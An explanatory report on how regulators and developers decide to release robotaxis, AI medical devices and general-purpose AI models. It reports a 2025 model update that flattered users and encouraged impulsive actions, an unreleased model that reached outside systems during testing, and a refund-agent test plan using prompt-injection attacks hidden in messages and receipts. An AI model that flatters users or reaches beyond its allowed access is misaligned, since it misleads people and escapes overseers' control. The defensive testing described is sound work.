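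The local authority can consider matters such as pick-up points, empty cars circling between trips, and whether the service fits local transport plans, without having to assess how well the car drives. According to *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), the transport department's reasons for this division of responsibility are that national agencies can apply one safety standard everywhere, and that taxi law doesn't fit a car that drives itself to the customer, because the difference between a hire car and a taxi disappears.

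Once a service is running, the company must report some incidents within 24 hours and others within 30 days. DVSA can change, suspend or withdraw the permit. Until the rest of the Act takes effect, the permit holder and its partners are also responsible for software updates and maintenance.

### Why London's first robotaxis had drivers

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that Transport for London had licensed the vehicles as private hire cars, not as automated vehicles. That licence requires a person to sit in the driver's seat, be ready to take over, and remain legally responsible for the whole journey. At the time, no company in London had finished even the first stage of the driverless permit process.

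TfL had authorised up to 15 cars for a year. Kersley's *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* (2026) reports that twelve were in service at the launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. The drivers were still there on 1 November, when EconoTimes published *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

The government had promised robotaxis by the spring. Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL had caused the delay by not producing the guidelines companies needed. Kersley, who interviewed people at TfL and the companies, gives a more complicated explanation that includes disputes inside TfL, a struggle at City Hall and technical problems. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole delay to regulation.

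The missing guidelines still matter because they give companies good reason to delay applying. A company that applies without knowing what TfL wants risks a refusal, and the Act gives it no specific right of appeal. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that TfL had promised guidance on consent but had not given a date. The six-week limit doesn't prevent this delay, because it starts only when DVSA asks for consent.

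The committee's elected members were not convinced by safety claims based on American cities. Siddartha Khastgir gave them similar advice in the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*, warning that technology tested elsewhere "cannot simply be assumed to be ready for London". Waymo's record supports this caution, since its reductions in crashes come from particular cities and types of road. The committee also heard no convincing plan for a passenger who falls ill or is assaulted in a driverless car, and found that the cars on trial could not take wheelchairs.

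It wants the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits, and to set limits on fleet size. In June the transport department had no plans to change the roles. A fleet limit would be useful for the same reason that Waymo's Safety Board uses one, but DVSA could make it a condition of the permit without giving TfL the whole decision on permits.

One weakness of the private hire route is that it relies on the driver to prevent harm, so it does not require the software review that a driverless car would face. Connick says the government's code of practice for trials expects companies to write a safety case, but the code is not legally binding. The death in Tempe happened with a person in the driver's seat, so TfL should want to know how Wayve's drivers are monitored, as well as whether they hold the right licence.

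### The United States

American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, but none yet tests how well an automated system drives. NHTSA can step in only after the launch.

States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and their rules differ widely. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses paid passenger services. The 50,000 test miles that California requires in each phase are very weak evidence about serious crashes. The permit is more useful as something the state can restrict, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways. A recall usually comes after a diagnosis and a repair have been found, whereas a permit restriction can take effect before anyone knows the cause.

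California's cities don't have the veto that London has. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city took its complaints to the federal government after traffic jams on 4 July and the earlier failures during power cuts.

Two bills in Congress would create federal rules. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (US Congress, 2026), which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, would require a manufacturer to write a safety case for each version of its automated system before selling vehicles that use it. The safety case would have to describe the operating domain, the hazard analysis and the acceptance criteria, and explain how the vehicle deals with emergency crews and school buses. NHTSA could see it on request. The manufacturer could choose its own acceptance criteria, as long as it concludes that there is no unreasonable risk.

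A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11. In June the parties on the full committee had still not reached agreement (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*).

The vote that Peters and colleagues describe took place in a committee, not the full House, despite that title. In May, the committee voted 62 to 2 to approve the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill with a section on automated trucks and buses. The transport department would have two years to write a standard under which a manufacturer uses a safety case to show that its vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. A person would still have to be on board when the vehicle carried dangerous goods or mainly children.

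That bill had not become law by mid-November, when campaigners were asking Democrats to abandon it. Wilson (2026) reports in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the committee from January, does not intend to start over. But the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

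NHTSA is moving in a different direction from the UN. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that the agency would develop tests of "behavioral competencies" so that a manufacturer can know for certain whether its vehicle passes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials plan to ask for public comments first and want to finish before the president's term ends in January 2029. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* repeated the promise on 3 September. NHTSA has also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles. If that proposal goes through quickly, carmakers would be free of the requirement before the public has the tests.

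Part of the reason for the American preference is legal. Sidley points out that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, so it is hard to base one on an official's opinion of an argument. The SELF DRIVE Act partly avoids this problem by letting NHTSA set "objective content requirements" for the safety case. An official could then check that a safety case contains a hazard analysis, but judging the quality of that analysis would be much harder.

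Fixed tests have the advantage of being the same for every developer. They are best at catching a car that fails consistently. A car that fails to stop for a loading school bus once in 50 encounters would still pass all ten test runs 82% of the time. Developers would also soon learn to prepare for the published scenarios. The strongest approval system would probably combine tests for a few hazards that every car must handle with a safety case for the rest.

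### Must a company hand over its safety case?

The most heated argument about the SELF DRIVE Act concerns the words "upon request". In testimony to Congress, Brooks (2026), who directs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". He objected that companies could launch without notifying the public or undergoing federal evaluation.

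Brooks also worried that the safety case would replace existing oversight. He read a draft from January as overriding many state and local rules, even where no federal safety standard existed. On that reading, a company could avoid scrutiny by state and local authorities by writing a document that nobody had checked. This objection is more serious than the lack of federal review alone, because California's power to restrict a fleet has already proved useful.

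Independent truckers make a related argument from experience. Todd Spencer, who heads their association, wrote to the House committee in March that the bill would allow driverless 80,000-pound trucks on the "unverified assertions" of companies with money at stake. *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would allow autonomous manufacturers to self-certify* (Abbott, 2026) reports that Spencer pointed to two existing self-certification schemes in trucking, one for makers of electronic logbooks and one for truck-driving schools. The government has had to remove many devices and thousands of training providers that did not meet the requirements. Spencer's members also have an interest, because they compete with driverless trucks for work, but the removals are on record.

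Developers have reasonable counterarguments. A single federal rule would spare them from satisfying different state laws on each route, which matters particularly for long-distance trucks. A safety case contains details of sensors, software and weaknesses that could help a rival or an attacker. Review could also delay releases. If ten developers each released 12 versions a year, and one team of officials needed six weeks to review a safety case, NHTSA would need 14 teams to keep up. An update that repairs a dangerous fault might wait in the same queue as minor updates.

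Most of these arguments apply to making companies wait for approval, not to making them submit a safety case. A company could file its safety case confidentially on launch day without delaying the launch. NHTSA could then read one in five, chosen at random. If a developer filed five poor cases, officials would have a 67% chance of reading at least one.

Filing the safety case would also give the regulator a record of what the company believed before a crash, which is hard to establish if the regulator asks for the document only afterwards. The filed copy shows which hazards the company had considered, what failure rate it predicted and when it should have stopped. Cruise's behaviour after its 2023 crash is a good reason not to leave the only copy with the company.

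Filing would not satisfy Spencer, who wants independent validation. Trucks may warrant it, since a loaded truck does far more damage than a taxi and travels much faster than most robotaxis. But requiring every case to be filed would clearly improve on the bill, at very little cost.

### What outsiders catch and what they cost

A company's own reviewers can know the system better than any official. Outside reviewers are most useful where the company has a reason not to look for problems or can't see them.

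The British scheme is well suited to finding local hazards. A bus operator or fire crew can spot a bad pick-up point that does not appear in a developer's crash data. London's committee raised passenger assault and wheelchair access, which Waymo's comparison with human crash rates does not measure. The UN rules are better for finding companies with poor procedures or unproven simulators. NHTSA sees reports from every developer, so it can recognise problems they share. In July it told the whole industry to stop cars from obstructing emergency crews, a problem that a company looking only at its own incidents might have dismissed as bad luck.

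None of these checks would reliably have caught Waymo's school bus fault before the release, since the company's own staff had all the data and missed it. An outside reviewer might have asked how many times the new version had encountered a school bus loading children in testing, but only if they already considered school buses important. Approval before launch also failed with the 737 MAX, because the FAA did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

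The harm from delay depends heavily on the size of the fleet. Suppose a London service had about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, as Waymo has had in America. If each car covered 50,000 miles a year, delaying 15 cars by a year would cause about two extra injury crashes, and delaying 4,000 cars would cause about 620. Nobody yet knows whether the London cars would do so well, and if they were worse than human drivers, the delay would prevent crashes instead.

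Slow approval of even a 15-car fleet can delay the larger fleet that follows. Regulators could reduce this delay by putting most of their effort into the later decisions. A company that files its safety case and accepts a tight limit on its fleet could get a quick answer, as long as the regulator can stop the service the same day. Officials would then do their longest review before the fleet grew from dozens of cars to thousands, when they would have local results to check against the company's predictions.

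Treating an authority's silence as consent saves time but is risky. Britain gives a local authority six weeks to respond before it is treated as consenting, and Brooks describes a draft American bill that would have automatically approved some exemptions from vehicle standards if NHTSA had not decided within a year. Such deadlines stop officials from blocking a product by ignoring it, but an understaffed office would approve applications it had no time to read, possibly including the most complicated ones. It would be safer to send an overdue application to a more senior official, who would have to decide it and give reasons.

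## Release decisions for medical software and general-purpose AI models

American law is stricter with medical software than with driverless cars. A robotaxi company can launch without federal approval, but a company usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling software that finds tumours in scans. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, still set most of their own release criteria.

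### Clearance by similarity

FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three routes to market. A high-risk device, such as one that keeps a patient alive, needs independent evidence that it is safe and effective. A device of low to moderate risk can use the 510(k) route if the manufacturer shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a product already on sale, known as its predicate. A device of that risk with no predicate goes through the De Novo route.

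Nearly all AI devices go through 510(k). For example, a company with software that marks possible lung tumours might pick a rival's product as the predicate, run its own on several hundred old scans with known diagnoses, and show that it finds about as many tumours with about as many false alarms. This is mostly a functional test. It is far cheaper than a trial with patients, and it works reasonably well if the predicate is good. According to FDA, under 2% of 510(k) devices have a class I or class II recall, the two more serious kinds, each year.

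The weakness is that the predicate may not have been tested properly either. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* points out that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. For example, if each new product is allowed to find two percentage points fewer tumours than the one before, a chain that starts with a product finding 94% of tumours can reach 84% five products later, even though every step looked equivalent. The article also reports that researchers have tested very few of these devices for their effect on patients. Software can mark tumours accurately and still not help patients if doctors ignore the marks.

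### The sepsis alert

The best-known example of a gap between a developer's figures and a hospital's experience is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert used a model from Epic, whose records system many American hospitals use, that scored patients' risk from their records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

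Their main measure was the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random scores would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. At the alert level they studied, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, even though it flagged 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the flagged cases were patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert could have helped most.

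These results come from one hospital and an earlier version of Epic's model, but they show why a hospital should test bought software on its own patients. It can do this without risk by running the software for a few weeks with the alerts hidden from clinicians, then comparing the alerts with what happened to the patients.

### Recalls and missing trials

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched FDA's recall records to 950 AI devices the agency had cleared, and used its public summaries to check whether each manufacturer had reported a clinical test. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general.

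Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.7. For devices from publicly traded companies, the figure was 5.9. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors' pressure for fast launches may explain the second result. Public companies may also sell more units, which would give users more chances to find a fault. The analysis adjusted for year of clearance and medical specialty, but not for sales.

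Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link. Among 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall, those with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher recall rate, but the uncertainty interval ran from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high. The two studies must also share many devices, so they are not independent. Missing validation is probably a warning sign, but neither study shows that a trial would have prevented the recalls.

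Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. The hospital's permission for its robots also expires, after 5,000 trips.

### Risk management and the English safety case

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, covers how software could hurt a patient, which a comparison with a predicate device doesn't require manufacturers to consider. Under the standard, manufacturers identify hazards, judge the risk of each, add controls and tell users about the residual risk, and they continue this work after launch.

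The health service in England has two further standards for its IT systems, and the second covers the deployer. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains how they differ:

| | ISO 14971 | DCB0129 | DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Hospital or other care provider |
| Whose risk counts | Patients, users and others | Patients | Patients |
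| Main question | How could this device cause harm? | How could this IT system harm patients? | How could it harm patients here? |
| Who sees the file | Manufacturer and regulators | The deployer too | Kept by the deployer |

A hospital might buy prescribing software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. In its safety case, the manufacturer might identify the hazard that no warning will appear if a new drug is missing from the software's list, and rely on the hospital to update the list every week. Shahidipour calls this a transferred control. Under DCB0160, the hospital has to decide who will update the list and what happens when that person is away. The manufacturer can't make these decisions for the hospital, which would not know they were needed without seeing the safety case.

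Care organisations must at present only "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although Shahidipour describes them as mandatory. Recent changes in the law allow future versions to bind both care organisations and IT suppliers. In 11 focus groups, manufacturers and care providers told NHS England that enforcement was insufficient and that the standards did not deal properly with AI. The standards also don't cover stand-alone medical software outside an IT system, so a tumour detector could be exempt from a requirement that applies to a drug-interaction checker.

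NHS England makes its own release decision for some suppliers. According to its *Clinical Safety*, NHS England's safety group issues a "Clinical Authority to Release" once the supplier has passed the required assessments, which include a hazard log and safety case.

Medical software needs evidence of both functional performance and safety. A sepsis alert, for example, needs accuracy testing to show whether it detects sepsis, even if its hazard log is good. It also needs a safety assessment of whether nurses will still respond to it after dozens of false alarms in a shift, which a good accuracy score can't show.

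### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers of learned software want to retrain it often, and a full review of each version would be slow. Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed FDA to approve planned changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts:

1. A description of each planned change.
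2. A protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests and the pass marks.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same structure. A manufacturer that follows its approved plan can release the new version without another submission, but a significant change outside the plan still needs one.

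The manufacturer of the tumour software might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. Its protocol could require the new version to find at least 92% of tumours on every type of scanner when tested on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. If the retrained version finds 95% on the new scanners and 89% on the old ones, it fails, and hospitals keep the previous version. The manufacturer can't relax the requirement for the old scanners after seeing the results.

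A plan's protocol should repeat the safety tests for the whole product, including parts that nobody meant to change. Testing only Waymo's new traffic predictions, for example, would probably have missed the school-bus fault.

### FDA and generative AI

Software that writes free text is harder to fit into this system. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the main difficulty is that users' inputs and the software's answers could vary so much that testing a representative sample may be impractical.

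The FDA suggests examining these devices somewhat as doctors are examined, without testing them on every patient they might meet. The manufacturer would first test the device's abilities and then confirm them in more realistic settings. The amount of evidence required would depend on how far the software directs or takes action and how bad a wrong answer could be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples from the FDA's paper. Advice on a cream for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, although both only provide information. The tests would also count errors in both directions, so a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department would fail too.

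FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly supports this because early trials can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. The trade makes sense for errors that show up quickly and can be corrected by staff. It is much less suitable for a missed cancer, which may not be discovered for a year.

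None of this is policy yet. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with competing views. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports that FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include drafting guidance on generative AI and finalising its January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their lives. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could take years.

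### Why general-purpose models are harder still

The hospital could list what its robots would encounter because it chose the corridors they used. The developer of a general-purpose model can't make such a list before release because users choose what to do with the model. One person uses it to write a wedding speech and another to decide whether to stop taking a medicine.

The operating domain can also change without any change to the software. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, wrote in May 2025 that people had started using the product for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. A hazard list written in 2024 could have been reasonable at the time and still have omitted one of the product's most sensitive uses.

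Testing by sampling has the same statistical limit for AI models as for cars. If a developer checks 10,000 realistic conversations and finds no dangerous answers, the test rules out only rates above about 1 in 3,300. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in spring 2025. If each person had one conversation a week, the test could not rule out 150,000 dangerous answers a week.

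### Thresholds, safeguards and safety cases

The leading developers deal with part of this problem by working backwards from a few possible catastrophes. They ask what a model would need to do to contribute to one, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and set a capability threshold there. They then test whether the model has reached it. If it has, they must add safeguards and check that these work before release. Typical safeguards are training the model to refuse, filtering out dangerous answers, and securing the model against theft.

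The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needed safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, so it needed safeguards during development too. Anthropic likewise has a lower threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold.

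Capability thresholds reduce the number of hazards a developer has to list. If a model knows too little to help with a weapon, the developer doesn't need to imagine every way a user might ask for that help. But it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt or an extra tool might bring it out. One answer is to assume that the model may have the ability. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) that the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. This approach puts the burden of proof on those who want fewer safeguards, just as the burden should have been on those who wanted to launch Challenger when the decision was debated the night before.

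With a major release, a developer usually publishes a system card, which describes the model, the tests and their results. The card often leaves readers to work out why the results are good enough, whereas a safety case must argue that they are. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

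The earlier review matters because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal testing. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This time limit is a good, measurable condition, but it doesn't include the time somebody takes to notice the problem and give the order.

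Some of this is becoming a legal duty. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit Californian and EU rules. According to that document, it depends partly on legal thresholds for the computing power behind a model, unlike the company's Preparedness Framework. Computing power is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

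Capability thresholds cover only a few severe harms, so they would not have stopped the release of an overly agreeable model, which is the most instructive release failure so far.

### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

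The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the new version's skills and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests, which could block a launch but mostly concerned malicious users. It gave the new version to a small number of ordinary users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old version. The users seemed to like the new one. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style,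 but nobody explicitly reported flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but OpenAI had no launch test for it.

OpenAI launched the new version of the model after good quantitative results, despite the unease of some testers. A problem became clear over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

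The user test measured functional performance, and OpenAI gave it more weight than a safety signal. The test was also a poor way to detect flattery, because users' ratings had helped to both train and evaluate the model. If users rate flattery highly, their ratings will favor a flattering model in both training and testing. A larger test would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the model.

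"Slightly off" is a vague complaint, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. But OpenAI's old version was working, so waiting a week would have done little harm. The testers could have used that week to try to find out what was bothering them, for example by asking the model to comment on obviously bad plans.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user tests look good. The company also promised to add tests for flattery, let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates as well as large ones. These are the right changes, but they still depend on someone being willing to act on a tester's doubt, because OpenAI set no numerical threshold at which a behaviour problem must stop a launch.

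OpenAI withdrew the update within days, far faster than Waymo repaired its school-bus fault, because it could centrally restore an old version for everyone, although this could not undo advice people had already followed.

### Buying a model and building on it

Most companies that release an AI product buy access to a model that another company trained, write instructions for it, and connect it to their own data and tools. The result is often an agent, a system that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

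FDA's discussion paper suggests a sensible principle for these companies, which is to evaluate the finished product in the form people will use. The developer's evidence still saves the deployer some work:

| Subject | What the developer's evidence can support | What the deployer should test |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons and other extreme misuse | Most of the case, if the system card covers this version | Any specialist data or tools that the product adds |
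| Accuracy | A shortlist of models to try | Results on the deployer's own past cases |
| Resistance to manipulation | A general idea of how easily attackers succeed | Attacks through the deployer's own emails, files and web pages |
| Security | The model provider's systems | Who and what the agent can reach |
| Updates | Notice of changes, and how long a version stays available | Every important test again on the new version |

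If the supplier can replace the model without warning, the deployer's test results may not apply to the version in use. The contract should fix the version and require notice before a change. Covington notes that FDA is asking device makers how they would detect such updates, and that the agency is considering confidential files in which model developers could give it information for device makers to rely on.

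A deployer can't count on blaming the supplier. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave wrong information about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

At launch, the most effective safety measure is often to withhold a permission. An agent that can't send money abroad can't be tricked into doing so. The deployer should begin by blocking irreversible or expensive actions, access to data the task doesn't need, and changes to the agent's own permissions. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because the model may not follow an instruction to respect them. The hospital's robots rely on a simple laser scanner for the same reason.

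### A checklist for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop receives 2,000 refund requests a week, of which 1,200 are for less than $50. It wants an agent to handle the small ones. Its release conditions might be:

1. Approve one model version, for refunds under $50 on orders from the past 60 days.
2. List the hazards with the staff who handle refunds now. The main ones are paying fraudsters, rejecting valid claims and revealing another customer's details.
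3. Let the agent approve a refund to the original card and do nothing else. It passes any claim it would reject to a person, and can open only the orders of the customer who has logged in.
4. Set the payment system to block refunds of $50 or more, second refunds on the same order, and all the agent's refunds once they reach $1,000 in a day.
5. Run the agent on 500 past requests without paying anyone. It must agree with experienced staff on 95% of them.
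6. Have people attack it 300 times, including with instructions hidden in messages and photographs of receipts. No attack may get past the limits or reveal another customer's data.
7. Give it one in ten of the small requests for four weeks, while a member of staff reads 50 of its decisions a week.
8. Stop it after one payment to the wrong account or one leak of customer data. Repeat steps 5 to 7 for every new version.

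Only the fifth condition is mainly functional, and its pass mark can be modest because a mistaken approval costs the shop less than $50. The third condition removes a hazard that would otherwise need a lot of testing, since the agent can't turn away a customer with a valid claim, though the customer may have to wait for a person.

If all 300 attempts in the attack test fail, the shop can rule out a success rate above about 1 in 100 for attacks of that kind, but a fraudster can try thousands of times and will invent new kinds. The daily limit therefore protects the shop more than this test does. The agent should pay out about 17 refunds a day at first, or roughly $500 if the average is $30. Even if a trick worked every time, the shop would lose no more than $1,000 a day until somebody noticed.

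### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these precautions into legal duties. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but it must make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them, which gives these dates:

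| Date | Duties that start |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to companies that build on them |
| 2 August 2026 | Companies must make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including many medical devices |

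Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system is the company that develops it or markets it under its own name. Before launch, the provider must manage the risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the Act's requirements. After launch, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that assess people's credit, must also examine the system's effect on people's rights before they start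 using it.

A company can become a provider without training a model. If it uses a general-purpose model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and markets the tool under its own name, it takes on the provider's duties for that tool. The model's developer has to supply information, but the company has to show that the finished product is acceptable.

The start date also gives developers a reason to launch early. In general, the high-risk rules apply to a system launched before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A developer with a hiring tool almost ready in November 2027 could avoid a good deal of work by launching it that month. Buyers can remove much of this advantage by asking for the same risk assessment, test results and instructions whatever the launch date.
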